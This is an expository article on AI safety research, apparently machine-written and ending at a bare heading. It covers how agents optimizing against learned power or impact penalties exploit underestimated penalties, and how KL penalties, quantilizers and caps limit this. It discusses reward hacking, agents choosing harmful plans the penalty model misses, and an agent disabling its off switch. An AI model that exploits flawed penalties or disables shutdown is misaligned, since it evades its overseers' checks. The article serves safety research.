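# Limiting optimization strength against learned power and impact penalties

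## What goes wrong when an agent searches hard against an estimated penalty?

An impact penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. A power penalty lowers the score when the agent gains money, access, control over its own off switch or other means of bringing about many kinds of outcomes. Researchers proposed these penalties because nobody can list in advance everything an agent should leave alone. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) give the example of a factory where designers want an agent to assemble widgets without spilling paint, breaking the conveyor belt or injuring anyone. The designers can easily specify the widget assembly, and they hope a general penalty will cover the rest.

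Outside toy environments, a learned model estimates the agent's penalty, and it sometimes makes mistakes. An agent that compares a handful of plans will seldom find one whose penalty is badly underestimated, but an agent that compares millions probably will, because it selects partly for low estimated penalties and some of the lowest estimates are mistakes. A more accurate model makes this rarer. Another response is to limit optimization strength, meaning how far selection on the agent's objective moves its behavior away from some starting distribution.

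### States, policies and attainable utility

Most of this research describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, and a transition rule that sets the probability of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward function R, which assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ.

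The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. The optimal Q-function assumes that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. The attainable utility of a reward function in a state is the highest optimal Q-value there, which is the best expected return an agent could obtain from that state. It measures ability regardless of what the agent intends, so a robot that holds the key to every room has high attainable utility for many goals even if it never opens a door.

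One can define power from the same ingredients. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a definition by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Roughly, their definition averages attainable utility over many reward functions, leaves out the reward of the current state (which the agent already has) and rescales the result by (1 − γ)/γ.

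### The attainable utility penalty, and why agents learn it

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the penalty that most of the later work builds on, attainable utility preservation (AUP). Besides the main reward R, the designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N. These can be random, and none of them has to be the goal the designers really care about. Writing Qᵢ for the optimal Q-function of Rᵢ and ∅ for the action of doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

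Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The penalty is the total change in what the agent could attain for the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing at that moment. Suppose doing nothing has Q-values of 8 and 5 for two auxiliary goals. Smashing a machine that matters to only one of them might change the values to 3 and 5, for a penalty of 5. Picking up a master key might change them to 12 and 9, for a penalty of 8. The agent maximizes R minus a coefficient λ times the penalty. The 2019 version also divides the penalty by a scale factor, and the 2020 version averages the changes instead of summing them.

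Turner and colleagues penalize gains in attainable utility as well as losses because an agent facing shutdown can raise its attainable utility, compared with doing nothing, by disabling the off switch. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Computing these Q-values exactly requires knowing the transition rule and going through every state for every auxiliary goal, so agents learn them from experience instead. In Q-learning, the agent stores a value for each state and action. After each step, it moves that value part of the way toward the reward it received plus γ times the best value it has stored for the next state. Turner and colleagues prove that the resulting penalty converges with probability 1, but the proof assumes unlimited exploration of finitely many states and actions. Their gridworlds had dozens of states. A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used SafeLife,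 a suite of puzzles that is based on Conway's Game of Life and has billions of states. An agent can visit only a tiny fraction of these, so a neural network has to estimate the Q-values for the rest.

The training schedule in SafeLife shows how errors can enter an estimated penalty. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network on the auxiliary Q-values for a million more, and then trained on its actual task for 3.9 million steps with the network frozen. During that last stage, the policy kept changing but the errors in the penalty were never corrected. The penalty still reduced side effects, so such errors don't necessarily make it useless.

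Some errors come from the penalty formula itself, even before any learning. Suppose that a robot will be shut down in two steps unless it disables its switch, and that the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. Doing nothing now loses little of that reward, since the robot could still disable the switch on the next step. The formula compares disabling the switch with doing nothing now, so the penalty is only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at γ = 0.996, the value used in the 2019 experiments.

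Other measures of power and impact also depend on estimates. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) list AUP's need for auxiliary Q-functions as a limitation and replace them with scores from any available evaluator, such as a smaller language model. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of an agent's influence over its surroundings, from records of what the agent did. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes objectives based on human power and leaves estimation in large world models to later work. It also warns that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models, leading to wishful thinking about how humans will behave.

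### How selection favors underestimates

From here on, a plan is a whole course of action, and R is the total reward it earns. P is its true penalty: the power gained or impact caused by the plan, as the designers would measure it with perfect knowledge. P̂ is the learned model's estimate, which is what the agent pays. The designers would like the agent to maximize R − λP, where the penalty coefficient λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against reward. The agent maximizes the proxy objective R − λP̂, and one can rewrite that as

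R − λP̂ = (R − λP) + λ(P − P̂)

The agent maximizes what the designers want plus λ times the amount by which the model underestimates the penalty. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model underestimates its penalty, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. Exploitation means choosing a plan for the second reason. The agent doesn't need to represent the error or intend to exploit it, because a blind search that keeps the highest-scoring plan is enough.

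How large the effect gets depends on how many plans the agent compares. Suppose that all the plans earn the same reward and have the same true penalty, and that the model's errors are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each estimate is unbiased taken singly. But the agent takes the lowest one, and the lowest of many draws is not a typical draw. An approximation by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, puts the expected extreme of n standard Gaussian draws at (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴. That gives:

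| Plans compared | Expected gap between the lowest estimate and the truth |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | about 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | about 4.9σ |

Smith and Winkler (2006) gave this effect its usual name in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They pointed out that a decision maker who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the best option should still expect it to turn out worse than estimated, purely because of the selection. The same bias arises with a single plan if the plan is adopted only when it passes a test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers one candidate change whose true effect is harmful by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement noise. If the system adopts the change only when the measured effect is positive, the measurements behind the adopted changes are too favorable by about 1.53 standard deviations on average.

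In the calculation with equal penalties, every plan has the same true penalty, so the agent is wrong about its plan but no worse off for having picked it. When true penalties differ too, the same paper gives the error as the expected extreme, times the spread of the estimates, times the share of their variance that is noise. If the true penalties are Gaussian and vary as much as the errors do, that share is one half, and the lowest of 1,000 estimates is about 2.3σ too low. The plan's true penalty is then also about 2.3σ below average, so the search did some good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes the equivalent observation about learned rewards: if independent noise of this kind were the only problem, more optimization would always increase true reward, but by less than the learned reward predicts. In its experiments, true reward fell under heavy optimization,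 so this kind of noise can't have been the only problem.

The harm may depend on how the estimation errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with normally distributed errors, the correlation between a measure and the goal behind it weakens very slowly as one maximizes the measure. With power-law errors, which are occasionally huge, the correlation can turn negative, so that raising the measure further works against the goal.

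Another problem is that errors are larger in some places than in others, and optimization leads the agent to those places. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate, stable and calibrated on historical data from random assignment. The option it ranks highest still achieves nothing, because that option lies where data were sparse. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this pattern extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. They consider it more worrying than the optimizer's curse because weak optimization may show no sign of the problem. A frozen penalty network seems especially exposed to it, because the agent goes on to find states outside the set the network learned from.

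### Four plans

A small made-up example illustrates the problem and can be used to try each remedy. An agent has four plans. The base policy π₀ is a reference behavior that the designers trust to some degree, such as an imitation of what people do. It chooses each plan with the probability shown.

| Plan | Reward R | True penalty P | Estimated penalty P̂ | Base probability | R − 2P̂ | R − 2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
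| A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.02 | −10 | −10 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 5 | −15 |
| D (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

A is useful and nearly harmless, and it is the plan the designers want. B earns the most reward but does great harm, which the model correctly predicts. C does as much harm as B for half the reward, but the model estimates its harm as zero. At λ = 2, an agent that maximizes the proxy objective picks C, which scores 5 against 4 for A. By the designers' measure, C is worth −15, the worst of the four, so the agent would have done better to do nothing, and better still to pick A.

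The base policy earns an average reward of 2.47 with an average true penalty of 0.67. The model's average estimate of that penalty is 0.57, only 0.1 too low, so the model looks accurate on ordinary behavior. A designer who checked it on 100 plans drawn from the base policy would have a 37 percent chance of never seeing C, the plan the maximizer always picks.

### What research on learned rewards can and cannot tell us

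Few experiments vary how hard an agent optimizes against a learned power penalty. Many do this for learned rewards, mostly models trained on human preferences and then used to train a language model or filter its outputs. Algebraically, a learned penalty is a learned reward with the sign reversed, so an agent that maximizes −λP̂ selects for errors in the estimate just as one that maximizes a learned reward does. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, an April 2026 survey, reports that the gap between learned and true reward grows with optimization strength, and that the problem persists whether developers train against the learned reward or only use it to pick among finished answers.

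The Gaussian picture also holds up better in this setting than one might expect. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained much smaller models on its preferences. They measured optimization strength by KL divergence, the expected log ratio of the agent's probabilities to the base policy's, in nats. The gain in true reward grew roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the divergence allowed. The gain from choosing among independent Gaussian draws using noisy information grows the same way. Because M enters through its logarithm, supporting twice the divergence takes roughly the square of the original number of comparisons. No one seems to have checked whether learned penalties behave alike, but if they do, collecting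 more data is a slow way to make strong search safe.

One difference between penalties and learned rewards, however, favors penalties. An AUP-style estimate is a sum of absolute values, so it cannot fall below zero. An error can at most reduce a harmful plan's penalty to zero, and no plan's proxy score can exceed its reward. A learned reward has no such ceiling unless someone adds one, and an error in it can make a worthless plan look better than every alternative. Because the penalty is never negative, it also never gives the agent a bonus for harm, and C wins in the example only because it earns a decent reward.

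This is only partly reassuring, because the floor limits the error in the score but not the harm. A plan with a true penalty of 10,000 can get an estimated penalty of zero as easily as one with a true penalty of 10. Large underestimates can occur only among harmful plans, since a plan with a true penalty of 1 can be underestimated by at most 1. For the same reason, the Gaussian figures above apply only where the true penalty is several times σ. The protection also depends on taking absolute values. A network that outputs the penalty directly, or a formula that gives credit for losing power, can produce a negative penalty unless the designers clip it at zero.

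A second difference counts against penalties, which must have the right size as well as the right order. A maximizer that works from a learned reward alone needs only the right order. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a learned reward that is wrong by the same constant everywhere does no damage, since it still ranks all outputs correctly. But an agent weighs a penalty against reward, so an error in the penalty's size can change which plan it picks. If the model in the example ranked all four plans correctly but put every penalty at a tenth of its true value, then at λ = 2, B would score 8 and A 5.8, and the agent would pick B. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) draws a similar contrast for agents that must keep a learned cost under a fixed limit.

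Constrained or safe reinforcement learning, the field that studies such agents, comes closest to direct evidence. Its objective has the same form, but the penalty is for costs the environment defines, such as entering a forbidden area, rather than for power. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) study agents that maximize estimated reward minus λ times the amount by which estimated cost exceeds a limit. They explain that even if the errors in estimated cost average zero, an agent that looks for low estimates will tend to choose actions whose cost is underestimated. To test this, they ran the trained policy for 100 episodes and added up the real costs. In a standard algorithm, the estimates were far too low, and the agent kept breaking its limit. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison with 1,000 episodes and two other algorithms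 in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. Estimates were consistently too low during training in various environments, and the paper attributes the violations to high-reward actions that wrongly looked safe.

Only part of this applies to AUP. In those algorithms, the cost model keeps learning from targets that depend on its low estimates, so the error compounds. In SafeLife, the penalty network learned to maximize an auxiliary reward and then stayed fixed, which prevents this feedback, but the agent still prefers actions with low estimates.

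Learned penalties can also fail in the opposite direction, by penalizing acceptable steps. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents with a reward for the outcome and a penalty for forbidden steps. A fixed, machine-checkable rule worked well as the penalty. When the agent's own model judged the violations instead, training had no effect in the comparable test, even though the judge caught every violation that the rule did. Li and Shi attribute this to false alarms on about 6 percent of steps, so the failure came from excess penalties rather than exploitation. They also found that a penalty with no outcome reward led agents to stop attempting the task, which amounts to choosing D. They advise penalizing only what a rule can verify, which is sensible where such rules exist, but no one has a simple rule for power.

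### Four ways to hold back the search

Some remedies change the estimate itself. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian correction, which pulls extreme estimates toward typical values. If every plan has the same prior and the same error variance, this removes the disappointment but doesn't change which plan is chosen. Wu and colleagues train several cost models and penalize the agent by the models' average plus a multiple of their disagreement. This does change the choice, but it misses any error that all the models share. The four methods below can leave the estimate unchanged and restrict how the agent uses it.

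KL regularization lowers the objective by a coefficient β times the KL divergence from the base policy, so the agent scores lower when it makes a plan much more likely than the base policy does. A quantilizer ranks plans by the proxy objective and samples from the best fraction q of the base distribution, instead of taking the single best plan. Early stopping ends training or search before the agent reaches the maximum of the proxy objective. A cap on the penalty coefficient λ keeps it from growing so large that an error in P̂ outweighs real differences in reward. In the example, C overtakes A only once λ exceeds 1.

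## How does a KL penalty toward a base policy limit exploitation, and when does it fail?

With a KL penalty toward the base policy, the agent maximizes

E[R − λP̂] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the agent's policy and β sets how much each nat of divergence costs. Developers of language models use the same objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a learned reward in place of R − λP̂ and the model they started with as the base policy. Almost all the experiments on KL penalties come from that setting, and the mathematics has to carry the results over to learned penalties.

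### The policy that a KL penalty produces

Write f = R − λP̂ for a plan's proxy score. The best policy under the objective is

π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(f(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀·exp(f/β) over all plans, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Because KL divergence is an average of logarithms, one can move the score inside the logarithm:

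E_π[f] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = β·E_π[log(π₀·exp(f/β)/π)] = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The term β·log Z is the same for every policy. KL(π‖π*) is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only policy that maximizes the objective. If imperfect training produces some other policy π, the objective falls short of its maximum by exactly β·KL(π‖π*). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, by setting the derivative with respect to each plan's probability to zero.

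*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) and in reinforcement learning by Ziebart (2010), and describes the language-model literature as largely rediscovering it. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which the base policy is the prior and exp(f/β) is the evidence that the score provides about each plan. On this reading, an underestimated penalty is misleading evidence, and β determines how much weight the agent gives it.

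A plan that the base policy never chooses keeps probability zero, however well it scores. For any two other plans, the agent multiplies the base policy's odds by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their scores. A very large β therefore leaves the base policy almost unchanged, and a β near zero gives the plain maximizer. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that the policies in between achieve the best possible score for their divergence from the base policy. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that lowering β never reduces this divergence.

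The table shows the four-plan example at λ = 2. A is the useful plan, C is the harmful plan whose penalty the model estimates as zero, and D is doing nothing. B has a probability of 2 percent in the base policy and 0.1 percent or less at every other β in the table.

| β | Chance of A | Chance of C | Chance of D | Expected true penalty | Expected R − 2P | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 37% | 1% | 60% | 0.67 | 1.13 | 0 |
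| 4 | 61% | 2% | 37% | 0.83 | 2.12 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 91% | 7% | 3% | 1.57 | 2.63 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 17% | under 0.1% | 2.50 | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 60% | under 0.1% | 6.36 | −7.33 | 2.47 |
| 0 (maximizer) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10 | −15 | 4.61 |

At β = 1, the agent picks C about 7 percent of the time and the expected true penalty is about 1.6, more than twice the base policy's. But the agent also picks A far more often, so it does much better than the base policy by the designers' measure. At β = 0.25, it picks C about 60 percent of the time, the expected true penalty is about 6.4, and doing nothing would be better. This can't be detected from the estimated penalty, which averages 0.91 at β = 1 and only 0.40 at β = 0.25, lower than under the base policy. The best β for this example is about 1.4, but finding it requires the true penalties.

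Experiments on learned rewards also show that a KL penalty can be too weak. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model against a learned reward and had a stronger model compare its answers with those of the starting model. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned reward but raised the trained model's win rate. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, on an ordinary learned reward, training with a KL penalty did much better than training without one. Training without the penalty did better when the reward model was built to err on the low side. A learned power penalty that erred on the high side would similarly leave fewer underestimates for a KL penalty to guard against.

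### Raising λ increases exploitation as well as deterrence

One might expect that a designer who worries about power should simply raise λ. Splitting the estimated penalty into the true penalty and the error shows the difficulty:

π* ∝ π₀ · exp(R/β) · exp(−(λ/β)·P) · exp((λ/β)·(P − P̂))

The ratio λ/β sets how strongly the agent avoids true penalties and, equally, how strongly it favors plans whose penalties the model underestimates. Each extra unit of underestimation multiplies a plan's probability relative to other plans by exp(λ/β). At λ = 2, this factor is about 7 when β = 1 and about 3,000 when β = 0.25.

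Holding β at 1 and changing λ in the example gives:

| λ | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected estimated penalty | Expected true penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 0.3% | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 3% | 0.97 | 1.2 |
| 2 | under 0.1% | 7% | 0.91 | 1.6 |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 31% | 0.57 | 3.6 |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 60% | 0.15 | 6.2 |

Going from 0 to 1 nearly eliminates B, whose harm the model predicts correctly. Going above 1 mostly penalizes A, whose small penalty is estimated correctly, and so drives the agent toward C.

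Differentiating the formula for π* with respect to λ, with β fixed, shows that the expected estimated penalty changes at the rate −Var(P̂)/β, so it never rises as λ increases. The expected true penalty changes at the rate −Cov(P, P̂)/β, where the covariance is over the plans the agent currently chooses. Raising λ therefore lowers the expected true penalty while plans with higher true penalties tend to have higher estimates, and raises it once the covariance becomes negative. This can happen among the agent's plans even if the estimates track the true penalties well across the base policy's plans.

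Designers can keep λ/β constant by raising β along with λ, but this weakens the effect of the reward factor, exp(R/β). With λ = 6 and β = 3, the chance of C is 5 percent instead of 60 percent, and the average reward is 2.4, slightly below the base policy's 2.47.

### A bound for errors with thin tails

How much exploitation a given divergence allows depends on how often the base policy's plans have very large errors. Suppose that under the base policy the underestimate P − P̂ has mean m and is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ. This means that log E[exp(t·(P − P̂ − m))] is at most t²σ²/2 for every t, or roughly that large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Then every policy π satisfies

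E_π[P − P̂] ≤ E_π₀[P − P̂] + √(2σ²·KL(π‖π₀))

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies this inequality to the gain in a learned reward, but it works for any function of the agent's output, including a penalty error. The derivation substitutes t·(P − P̂) for f in the identity above, with β = 1. Because KL(π‖π*) cannot be negative, t·E_π[P − P̂] − KL(π‖π₀) is at most log E_π₀[exp(t·(P − P̂))]. The sub-Gaussian condition limits this logarithm to tm + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the expected underestimate exceeds m by at most KL(π‖π₀)/t + tσ²/2, and t = √(2·KL(π‖π₀))/σ minimizes this bound.

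At a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, the expected underestimate can rise by at most σ. The limit is 2σ at 2 nats, 4σ at 8 nats, and 10σ at 50 nats. These limits hold for any search method, because the inequality covers every policy with that divergence. Mroueh makes the same point about rewards, where a better training algorithm cannot raise the limit.

An agent can also get close to this bound when the errors are Gaussian. Mroueh proves that picking the best of n samples from the base policy produces a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For 1,000 samples that is 5.9 nats, which gives a bound of 3.4σ. The lowest of 1,000 independent Gaussian estimates of the same true penalty is about 3.2σ too low. For a million samples, the bound is 5.1σ and the lowest estimate is about 4.9σ too low.

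This gives a guarantee about the objective the designers want, R − λP. Since π* scores at least as well as the base policy on the full objective, its proxy score must exceed the base policy's by at least β·KL. Exploitation can inflate that gain by at most λ√(2σ²·KL). In the worst case over all possible divergences, the optimal policy's expected R − λP is therefore at most λ²σ²/(2β) below the base policy's. The guarantee does not require the errors to be independent of anything else. But the worst-case loss grows with λ², so a designer who doubles λ must quadruple β to keep the same bound.

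The bound's weak point is σ, which must satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition and can be much larger than the standard deviation of the errors. In the example, the underestimate is 10 with probability 0.01 and zero otherwise, so its standard deviation is about 1, but the smallest valid σ is about 3.3. At β = 0.25, the expected underestimate rises by 5.9. The bound allows a rise of 7.3 with σ = 3.3, but using the standard deviation instead would give a limit of 2.2, which the actual rise exceeds. A designer who estimated σ from the spread of errors in a sample of ordinary plans could easily make this mistake, and would get an estimate of zero if the sample didn't include C.

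The guarantee is also loose. In the example at β = 1, it allows the agent to do up to about 21 points worse than the base policy, but the agent does 1.5 points better.

### Heavy tails

The bound weakens as large errors become more common. For sub-gamma errors, whose tails lie between Gaussian and exponential, Mroueh's version adds a term to the bound proportional to the KL divergence itself. For heavier tails, no bound in terms of KL exists.

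Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for learned rewards. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, but Gaussian and exponential distributions are not. Their first theorem is that for any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean, any number M, however large, and any positive ε, however small, there is another distribution whose mean is above M and whose KL divergence from Q is below ε.

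The proof moves a small amount of probability above a high threshold t, raising the probability of exceeding t to c/t, where c is a constant. Since every value above the threshold is larger than t, the mean rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is about (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so as t grows, the KL divergence shrinks to zero while the mean still rises by about c or more.

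Suppose, for example, that the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² for x above 1. Raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred adds about 20 to the mean and requires a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Raising the chance of exceeding a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 20 but requires only 0.00015 nats. With a standard Gaussian, raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 to one in a hundred would require about 5,000 nats.

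Kwa and colleagues extend the result from distributions of numbers to policies in environments where each action has a fixed result and the return depends only on the final state. A language model writing an answer fits this description, because each token extends the text and the reward model scores the finished text. If returns under the base policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. When the true utility is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model, such a policy may be no more useful than the base policy, a failure they call catastrophic Goodhart.

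Two theorems give more encouraging results for light tails. If a quantity is light-tailed under the base policy, limiting the KL divergence also limits how far the quantity's mean can move, and that movement approaches zero as the divergence does. And if a learned reward is the sum of true utility and error, which are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty's weight β approaches zero.

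The same kind of failure can occur without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same split between heavy and light tails, under slightly stronger assumptions, for an agent that samples only from the base policy's outputs that score above a threshold.

### Light tails are not enough if errors depend on quality

The encouraging result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true utility is a standard Gaussian. When utility lies between −1 and 1, the error is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. The learned reward is unbiased at every level of utility, and neither utility nor error has a heavy tail. But an extremely high score most likely comes from middling utility and a huge error, so expected utility falls back toward zero as the required score rises.

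Real reward models show a related pattern. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. When they do, and both groups' scores are Gaussian, picking the best of a few answers favors correct ones because of their higher average, but picking the best of very many favors incorrect ones because of their wider spread. Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point as exp(Δμ²/(2Δσ²)) answers, where Δμ is the gap between the averages and Δσ the gap between the standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the turning point is about 3,000 answers.

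A KL penalty has the same weakness. The formula for π* multiplies the weight of a group with Gaussian scores by exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the variance term dominates as β shrinks. With the same numbers, lowering β reduces the share of incorrect answers until β reaches about 0.63. Below that, the share grows, and below about 0.31 it exceeds the base policy's.

Learned penalties probably violate the independence assumption more severely than learned rewards do, because a penalty estimate can't fall below zero, so the largest underestimates are all for harmful plans. The encouraging theorem also requires utility to have no upper limit, but R − λP can never exceed R. For penalties, then, neither thin tails nor a low average error implies that a small β is safe.

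### What tests of reward models have found

Kwa and colleagues checked whether reward models available in 2024 gave heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores were approximately Gaussian, and so light-tailed, for the chat model's texts and for random tokens on the smaller model. The results for random tokens on Starling were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest that a reward model's errors are also light-tailed, but don't prove it.

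Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable under the chat model that using it 1 percent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising average reward by less than 0.03. An agent could raise its reward far more with the same divergence by favoring ordinary answers with good scores. They acknowledge that their search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

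Heavy optimization against reward models reduces true reward. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this loss comes from dependence between error and utility rather than from heavy tails, and the results of Yano and colleagues support that explanation.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that widely used reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. In one experiment, they made the tails heavier by raising the size of each learned reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. They then trained a small language model with a KL penalty at β = 1 and scored its answers with a stronger reward model. As the KL divergence grew, the transformed reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. The transformation doesn't change how answers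 are ranked, so the difference came from the size of the scores alone. Training with higher-order Rényi divergences, a family that includes a relative of χ², avoided the collapse.

In their other experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the reward scores unaltered. They trained a model to find token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model would score highly, using an attack that can produce nonsense text. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian, and a separate reward model's scores again rose and then fell. Rewards that are light-tailed on ordinary text may therefore be heavy-tailed on the text that an optimizer finds. Because this was a deliberate attack with the prompt hidden from the reward model, it shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

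### What heavy-tailed power would mean

Kwa and colleagues discuss rewards, not power penalties, so applying their first theorem to power is an inference and not a published result. But the theorem covers any heavy-tailed quantity with a finite mean, and the true penalty P can be such a quantity. If power is heavy-tailed across the plans that the base policy might choose, a KL limit alone would not cap expected power, because for any amount of power and any divergence, some policy within that divergence has expected power above that amount.

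The assumption is plausible. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent's gains in money or access could well be too, with most plans gaining almost nothing and a few gaining an enormous amount. A base policy that imitates people would inherit some of this heavy tail, because people occasionally build very large companies.

A KL penalty can still permit large changes in attainable utility, even though attainable utility has a maximum and so cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. With auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.996, a single action can change it by at most 250 per auxiliary goal. Reward models that read texts of limited length are also bounded, and Kwa and colleagues argue that a distribution is heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it over that range. If the base policy makes a change of 250 once in a million plans,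 a policy that does so once in a hundred has an expected change of about 2.5, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.08 nats.

### Why training may never find such a policy

The theorem shows only that a dangerous policy exists close to the base policy. An agent might not adopt that policy, for several reasons.

Kwa and colleagues point out that even for learned rewards, low-divergence policies are only one of many families of policies that score well, and the result depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow, which could allow true utility to grow too. They are less optimistic about the common practice of adjusting β during training to hold the divergence near a target. An agent at its divergence limit can still raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme, and it can stay within the limit by letting the quality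 of its ordinary answers fall.

Training also has trouble reaching plans that the base policy almost never chooses. Policy gradient, the standard way to train language models on a reward, raises the probability of outputs that score above average, and each output contributes to this change in proportion to its current probability. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a learned reward is wrong only on outputs with low enough initial probability, training on it with policy gradient gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. This holds even if the calculation includes every output, not just the sampled ones. However, the proof covers a simplified model with rewards between −1 and 1, and the threshold for "low enough" shrinks exponentially with training time. The result also offers no protection against an agent that plans by searching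 directly for high scores, since search can reach a rare plan without sampling it many times first.

The floor at zero also helps limit exploitation of a learned penalty. If a learned reward has heavy-tailed error, the agent can keep earning more by finding plans with larger errors. But once a penalty estimate reaches zero, the agent gains nothing by choosing a more harmful plan that earns the same reward.

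The formula for π* implies that no plan's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(f_max/β)/Z, where f_max is the highest proxy score. Since true penalties are never negative, the expected true penalty can't grow by more than that factor either, no matter how wrong the estimates are or how heavy the tail is. In the example, the factor is 6.7 at β = 1, so the expected true penalty can't exceed 6.7 times the base policy's 0.67, or about 4.5. At β = 0.25 the factor is about 60, so the bound offers little protection.

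This limit applies only to the exact optimum π*, which training never reaches. Any other policy π scores β·KL(π‖π*) lower on the objective. If true power is heavy-tailed under π*, a policy can have enormous expected power while scoring only negligibly lower. The objective would not favor moving to such a policy, but if training reached one by accident, the difference in score would be too small to correct it reliably.

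### Bounded scores

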